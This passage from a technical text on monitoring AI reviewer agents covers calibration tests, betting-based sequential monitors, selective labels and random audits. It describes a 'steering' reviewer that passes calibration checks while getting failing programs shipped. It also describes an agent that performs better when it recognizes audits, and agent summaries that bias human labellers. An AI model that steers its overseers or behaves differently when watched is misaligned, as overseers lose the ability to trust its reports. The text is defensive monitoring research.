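The steering reviewer gets 50% more programs through, and 40% of the programs it gets through fail. Its calibration record is perfect, yet the controller does no better than it would with a sender that knows nothing. Refitting the evidence model changes nothing, because 60% of the programs given a probability of 0.6 do pass. The calibration test protects the controller from larger false claims. If a failing program caused a loss of 9, as in the first section, the controller would ship only at 8/9 or above, and this reviewer could not regularly report probabilities that high without failing the test.

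Senders may blur their forecasts for reasons other than wanting to be accepted. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform longer, while precise ones improve its reputation. For some weights on these two aims, the best of the platform's calibrated policies is to state 15% and 85%.

They also replace the calibration test with a receiver that learns from its own past payoffs and rarely chooses actions that have done clearly worse than others. An informed sender can still guarantee itself at least the persuasion payoff against such a receiver, and sometimes more. Learning from past payoffs therefore doesn't prevent steering if the sender controls what the receiver learns from.

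### What to conclude from a good record

A small calibration error over a long record is evidence that the sender's past statements matched the frequencies in the cases it judged. Such a record also matters for decisions, because Jain and Perchet prove that a receiver who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as one who repeats the best single action every time. In the table, that action is to order another check for every program, at a loss of 1. With the steering reviewer, the controller's loss is also exactly 1, so it does no better than this guarantee. If conditions are stable, a good record is also evidence that the sender has not regularly exaggerated.

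Finding out whether the sender knows anything, and whether it passes on what it knows, requires a second source. Both sources must judge the same programs, because a Brier score of 0.22 may be excellent on hard programs and poor on easy ones. If a second reviewer scores 0.16 on the same programs, the first reviewer's forecasts left out information that someone could have had.

The controller can also check for differences among cases that the sender treated alike. Of the programs to which the steering reviewer gives 0.6, two thirds have a true probability of 0.8 and one third have 0.2. A second reviewer that truthfully reports the same information would separate these groups, and testing about 21 programs from each group would usually be enough to show the difference. In the terms of the earlier section on combining messages, the first reviewer's forecasts are calibrated but not cross-calibrated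 with the second's. An ignorant sender would also fail this comparison, so failure does not show that the sender is strategic.

The second source needs the same skill and independence as the critic in the earlier example of competing agents. The controller, not the sender, should also choose which programs to compare.

A difference between the two reviewers shows that better information was available, but the first reviewer may never have had it. A log of the checks that reviewer ran can help settle this. If the log shows that the reviewer saw a failed check before stating 0.6, the controller has reason to suspect steering. If the reviewer never ran the check, the controller can require it in future.

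## Monitoring a deployed evidence model

A good calibration record covers only past cases, and the reviewer, its instructions or the tasks can change later. A team that relies on an evidence model therefore has to keep checking it. The team can use a message monitor, which compares new messages and scores with old ones, or an outcome monitor, which compares the controller's probabilities with what happened. Only the outcome monitor requires tested programs.

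### Watching only the messages

Message monitors are easy to run and fast. If the share of reviews about long programs rises from half to 80%, a simple test will usually detect the change within about 15 messages. But the change is harmless if the evidence model receives program length along with the message, because its probabilities remain correct, and the monitor would raise an alarm anyway.

The visible size of a change in a model's inputs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained networks on clean images and tested them on altered ones. Of the distortions they applied to handwritten digits, only moving the digit consistently hurt accuracy, though it looks like the mildest to a person. When they added fog to photographs at three strengths, only the strongest was consistently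 harmful.

A message monitor can also miss a harmful change. Suppose a new prompt leads the example reviewer to approve 65% of good programs and 35% of bad ones, instead of 80% and 20%. If half of all programs are good, the reviewer still approves half of them, but the share of approved programs that are good falls from 80% to 65%. A monitor that tracks only the approval rate would miss this change. No message monitor can distinguish the two worlds of reassuring reviews in the previous section on recalibration, because both produce identical messages.

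Some methods estimate the missing outcomes from the deployed model's own confidence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that these methods require assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate. For an evidence model, that calibration is what is in doubt.

A team can sometimes prove that a source is miscalibrated from its messages alone, without observing outcomes. If an agent always gives a probability of 0.8 to "all tests pass" and 0.4 to "at least one test fails", the two calibration errors must add up to at least 0.2. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) derives lower bounds on calibration error from contradictions of this kind, including a bound that a team may check at any time. But coherent probabilities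 can still be wrong, and probabilities that a controller has scaled to sum to one never contradict each other in this way.

### Betting against the controller

An outcome monitor checks the data repeatedly, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. An ordinary 5% test limits false alarms to 5% if the analyst checks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared single and continuous checking in a simulation, using a 10% test on up to 1,000 coin flips. The false alarm rate stayed near 10% when they checked once, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restored the limit but made the test much less sensitive.

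Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, avoid the problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the forecaster. For a yes-or-no outcome, the monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each tested program by

$$E_t=1+\lambda_t\,(p_t-Y_t)$$

where p_t is the controller's probability, Y_t is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ_t is a stake chosen before the outcome is known. A positive stake bets that the controller is overconfident. With p = 0.8 and λ = 1.25, a failure doubles the capital and a pass multiplies it by 0.75. If the controller is calibrated, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

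By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, without going into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 would give an average above 1, which is impossible with fair bets. The team can therefore check the capital after every program and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

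Suppose the controller assigned a 0.8 probability of passing to each of 30 tested programs, and 12 of them failed. The capital is then 0.75¹⁸ × 2¹² ≈ 23, which is enough for an alarm. With 6 failures, the number expected from a calibrated controller, the capital would be about 0.06.

The stake determines which errors the monitor can find. A stake of 1.25 works best if the true pass rate is 60%, and the monitor's capital then reaches 20 after about 29 programs on average. If the true rate is 75%, this stake tends to lose capital even though the controller is overconfident, and a stake of 0.31 suits that rate better. The monitor can put half its capital on each stake, since an average of fair bets is also fair. At worst, one half has to grow 40-fold by itself, which takes about 35 programs instead of 29 at a true rate of 60%, and about 500 instead of 410 at 75%.

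Arnold and colleagues developed their tests for weather forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as one for temperature. In their simulations, the tests had power comparable to established tests that allow only one look at the data. They also describe a forecast whose bias changes direction halfway through the year. A single test at the end could miss the bias because the two halves offset each other, but the capital could already have reached the threshold in the first half.

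Errors can also cancel across kinds of case. If approved short scripts pass 90% of the time and approved long programs 70%, a pooled probability of 0.8 is correct on average when the two are equally common, so bets on all approvals gain nothing. Bets on approved long programs alone would reach 20 after about 106 tests. *Bet on Features* (2026), which audits quantile forecasts, likewise distinguishes overall calibration, the weakest requirement, from calibration with respect to every listed feature, the strongest.

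### Monitoring the loss instead

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the average loss rather than calibration. They compute an upper confidence bound on the loss in the source data and a lower confidence bound on the loss since deployment. The lower bound stays valid however often the team checks it. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The method makes no assumption about how the data may shift, but it requires outcomes and a loss with a fixed maximum, so it works with the Brier score but not with log loss.

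A loss monitor can raise an alarm when a calibration monitor does not. Suppose a controller correctly gives approved short scripts a probability of 0.9 and rejected ones 0.1, and gives approved long programs 0.7 and rejected ones 0.3. If the share of long programs rises from half to 80%, the controller's Brier score worsens from 0.150 to 0.186, which may trigger the loss monitor even though every probability is still correct and no recalibration is needed.

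The opposite happens in the earlier example, where the share of good programs falls to 20% and only half of the approved ones pass. The reviewer's accuracy does not change, so a controller that keeps its old probabilities also keeps its Brier score of 0.16. The loss monitor would never detect this change, while a well-chosen bet on approved programs would reach 20 after about 13 tests. A team that acts on thresholds needs the calibration monitor, and the loss monitor is a useful addition.

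True outcomes do not help a monitor distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones if it looks for any change. Podkopaev and Ramdas also examined conformal test martingales, which bet that new cases differ from earlier ones and gain capital when the bets succeed. Even with a score based on true outcomes, these martingales behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. When the harmful shift was present from the first case, the capital did not grow, because there was no earlier period without the shift to compare against.

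### The price of detecting a small change

Suppose the controller states 0.8 and the team wants to detect a fall in the true pass rate to 75%. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detection, the usual approximation gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.842\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 420$$

If one message in ten gets a score of 0.8 and the team checks one outcome in twenty, 420 tested cases require 420 × 10 × 20 = 84,000 messages. Larger changes are far cheaper to detect:

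| True pass rate when the controller states 0.8 | Tested cases, single look | Messages | Average tested cases, best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 420 | 84,000 | 410 |
| 70% | 110 | 22,000 | 110 |
| 60% | 29 | 5,800 | 29 |
| 50% | 13 | 2,600 | 13 |

The averages for the bet are slightly too low, because the capital usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. The number of cases needed also varies widely. At a true rate of 75%, the capital reaches 20 within 420 cases only about two thirds of the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 600 cases. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, a 2026 paper, gives this loss of power at a fixed maximum sample size as a reason to prefer its own approach, which predicts the result that the full sample would give.

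A team with few true outcomes can supplement them with labels from another AI model. In Zhang and colleagues' risk-monitoring method, a model labels many unchecked cases, and the checked cases are used to correct its bias. Suppose the model labels 10% of programs as failures, both among the unchecked programs and in a random sample of checked ones, but 25% of the checked programs actually fail. The estimated failure rate is then 10% + (25% − 10%) = 25%. The correction works even if persuasive wording misled the labelling model, as long as the team picks the checked cases at random.

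The gain depends on how accurate the model's labels are. If a labelling model were right about 80% of good and bad programs, independently of the reviewer, and there were 19 unchecked cases for each checked one, the number of tested cases would fall from 420 to about 300. In an experiment with a question-answering model, Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 model-made labels per step. The error rate exceeded the allowed level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm around step 500, while a monitor that used only the true labels raised one around step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and an adaptive weight on its labels, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

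### A long healthy history

A monitor can take longer to detect a failure after a long healthy period. The bet with a stake of 1.25 loses capital while the controller is calibrated, and after 100 healthy cases it typically has about a ten-thousandth of its starting amount. If the pass rate then falls to 60%, the bet needs about 116 tests to reach a capital of 20, compared with 29 if it had begun from its starting amount. Monitors that learn their bets from past data have a similar problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) shows that its monitor can need more cases after a change before its capital starts to grow if the healthy history is longer, though it needs fewer when the change is large.

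An average over all tests since deployment also responds slowly to change. If 20% of the first 1,000 tested programs failed and the failure rate then doubles, the running average does not exceed 25% until about 333 more programs have been tested. Podkopaev and Ramdas test such running averages when the data may drift, as do Zhang and colleagues.

One remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas take from a 1971 result by Lorden, is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, it takes at least 1,000 tested cases on average for a false alarm to occur. The fall to 60% then takes about 66 tested cases to detect, however long the healthy period was. The guarantee is weaker than before, since a false alarm will eventually happen. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another detection scheme and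 shows that its expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

### Available Guardrails

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both detection and repair. They studied gates that act on a prediction only if its score passes a threshold and otherwise abstain. A gate's precision is the share of its accepted predictions that are right, and its coverage is the share of all cases it accepts. The usual target was a precision of 0.90, certified on labelled data.

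Priye and colleagues ran the shift experiments on five models that sort user requests into categories, with 30 repetitions each. In one set, more of the requests fitted none of the categories, which is a prior shift. In the other, they turned a share of confident, correct predictions into errors without changing the inputs, which is a conditional shift.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
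|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category | Keep the old gate | 0.753 | Not given |
| Same | Reweight using the true shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Same | Reweight using estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| 5% conditional shift | Recalibrate on new labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% conditional shift | Recalibrate on new labels | No gate certified | 0 |

Reweighting with estimated shares kept more coverage but missed the target. Reweighting the inputs could not help with the conditional shift because the inputs were unchanged. New labels restored the precision at 5% severity, but coverage fell by roughly half.

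Priye and colleagues' monitor detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. They do not define a probe. If it means a request, the monitor had only about 100 labels, because it labelled 5% of traffic. Even a single-look test needs about 540 labels to detect, for example, a rise in errors from 5% to 7.5%. If a probe means a labelled request, the monitor had 2,000 labels, and 11.3% is surprisingly low. The monitor also divided its false-alarm allowance among two signals and 40 checkpoints, so a betting test might do somewhat better, but no test could reliably detect such a small shift with 100 labels.

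### Late, missing and slanted outcomes

The betting test multiplies its capital after each outcome, which is valid only if the outcome arrives before the next forecast. Suppose ten programs depend on one outside service, so that all ten pass with probability 0.8 and all ten fail with probability 0.2. A forecast of 0.8 for each is calibrated. But if all ten forecasts are made before any results arrive, the ten bets multiply the capital by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 whenever the programs fail. The probability of a false alarm is then 20%, four times the 5% limit.

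*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) discusses two repairs, a stricter stopping rule and a modified process that loses much of its power. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a threshold of e ln(k)/α (e ≈ 2.718) for a test designed for forecasts k steps ahead. With k = 10 and α = 0.05, this threshold is 125 instead of 20. A simpler repair for batches is to average the ten multipliers instead of multiplying them, which keeps the bet fair however the outcomes depend on each other. But with the same stake, detecting a fall to 60% among independent programs would take about 140 tests instead of 29.

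Many teams learn outcomes only for the programs they ship, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose half of all programs are good, and the reviewer becomes stricter, approving 40% of good programs and 10% of bad ones. An approval still has a likelihood ratio of 4, so 80% of approved programs pass, as the controller predicts. But 40% of rejected programs are also good, while the controller gives them only a 0.2 probability of being good. No monitor will find this error unless the team tests some rejected programs.

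Selective labels can also bias a refit. Suppose a person inspects programs that the controller rates at 0.8 and stops half of the bad ones. Of every 100 such programs, 80 good ones and 10 bad ones ship, so 89% of the shipped programs are good. A model fitted on shipped programs would predict 0.89, which is too high for a program nobody has inspected.

Sometimes the framing that influences the controller also influences the labels. Suppose the controller predicts that 80% of approved programs work, but only 60% do. If the person who records the outcomes first reads the agent's summaries and marks half of the broken programs as working, the recorded rate is also 80%. More labels of this kind would only make the monitor look more reliable. Outcomes should come from a source that does not depend on the message, such as tests the agent has not seen or a person who receives only the program.

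### What random audits repair

In a random audit, the team picks cases at random, including ones the controller rejected, and determines their outcomes. If the team tests every approved program and a random 5% of the rejected ones, each audited rejection represents 20 rejected programs. The stricter reviewer rejects 750 of 1,000 programs. The team audits about 38 of these and finds that about 15 pass, which implies that roughly 300 of the 750 are good. Auditing about 29 rejections is usually enough to detect that 40% of rejected programs pass, not 20%.

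The weights work because the team knows each program's chance of an audit and no program has a chance of zero. The chances need not be equal. Auditing 5% of 84,000 messages takes 4,200 checks, of which only 420 are for messages that score 0.8. If the team audited every message with that score and no others, it would get the same 420 checks from 4,200 messages, but it would learn nothing about the other scores. A mixed plan audits messages with scores near the decision threshold most often and gives the rest a small chance of an audit.

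An audit that reruns every check, including those the agent did not mention, also shows how the agent selects what to report. It still requires a trustworthy way to determine outcomes, and it rarely covers unusual cases. If a problem affects one program in 1,000 and the team audits one program in 20, the team will audit about one affected program in every 20,000 programs.

Audits measure ordinary behavior only if the sender cannot tell which cases the team will audit. Suppose approved programs used to pass 80% of the time, and still do when the sender expects an audit, but now pass only 60% of the time when it does not. If the sender recognizes half of the audits, the audited pass rate is 70%. The fall then looks half as large as it is, and detecting it takes about 110 audits instead of 29. If the sender recognizes all of the audits, they show no change. This can happen without a plan to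 deceive, since audited tasks may come with a different prompt or more time, and an agent may do better work under those conditions.

The team should therefore draw the audited cases at random after the agent has submitted its work, and change nothing beforehand. A message monitor can help check this by comparing audited and unaudited messages. If the draw comes after submission, the two groups should differ only by chance, so a clear difference in length, tone or approval rate means that something revealed the audit or biased the draw.

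### After an alarm

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest monitoring the evidence model with rolling calibration checks or proper scores. When these show drift, the controller should temper its updates more strongly, pool dependent evidence more cautiously, abstain, or refer the case to a person. The best response depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose shipping a failing program incurs a loss of 4 and another check incurs a loss of 1, so the controller ships when the probability that the program passes is at least 0.75. With the original reviewer, 20% of approved programs fail, and shipping one has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With the lenient reviewer described earlier, only 61% of approved programs pass, and the expected loss is 1.55. Ordering a check instead saves 0.55 per approved program if the change is real and wastes 0.2 if the alarm is false. The check is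 worthwhile if the probability of a real change is above about 27%, so the team can start ordering checks before it has strong proof of a change.

The loss before the alarm can be larger than the loss from either mistake afterwards. A well-chosen bet detects this lenient reviewer after about 33 tested approvals. If the team tests one approved program in twenty, the controller ships about 660 approved programs before the alarm and loses about 360 units more than it would have with extra checks.

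Weakening the updates is the quickest response and needs no new outcomes. Halving the exponent on this reviewer lowers the probability after an approval from 0.80 to 0.67, below the shipping threshold. It also weakens this reviewer's rejections, so the controller will order checks for some programs that it should have turned down. The team should lower the exponent only for the source that changed, but an alarm does not identify that source. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* notes that the capital does not show what kind of miscalibration is present.

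Abstention and referral use up human review capacity. The lenient reviewer approves 77.5% of all programs, so referring every approved program would send more than three quarters of the work to people. If they can check only a tenth of it, the rest has to wait or ship unchecked. People should also see the program and its test results before the agent's account, since the agent's wording may sway them too.

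Refitting repairs the probabilities but requires outcomes from after the change, and more of them if the team wants a guarantee. Priye and colleagues calculate that a team needs 179 accepted, labelled cases for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision at 95% confidence if the true error rate is 5%. Certifying fifty groups at once, such as fifty kinds of task, takes 450 cases per group at that error rate and 13,407 per group at 9%.

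Referral can supply these outcomes, because a person or a test suite then checks each program the controller would have shipped. A team that refers all approved programs for a while collects outcomes twenty times as fast as with 5% audits. Each outcome should record whether the program worked as submitted, before any fixes.

Before refitting, the team can use the new outcomes to find out what changed. If the reviewer still approves the same shares of good and bad programs as before, correcting the prior is enough. After refitting or correcting the prior, the team has to restart the monitor with a capital of 1. Each restart carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a team that refits every week should expect at most two or three false alarms a year if every new model is perfectly calibrated.
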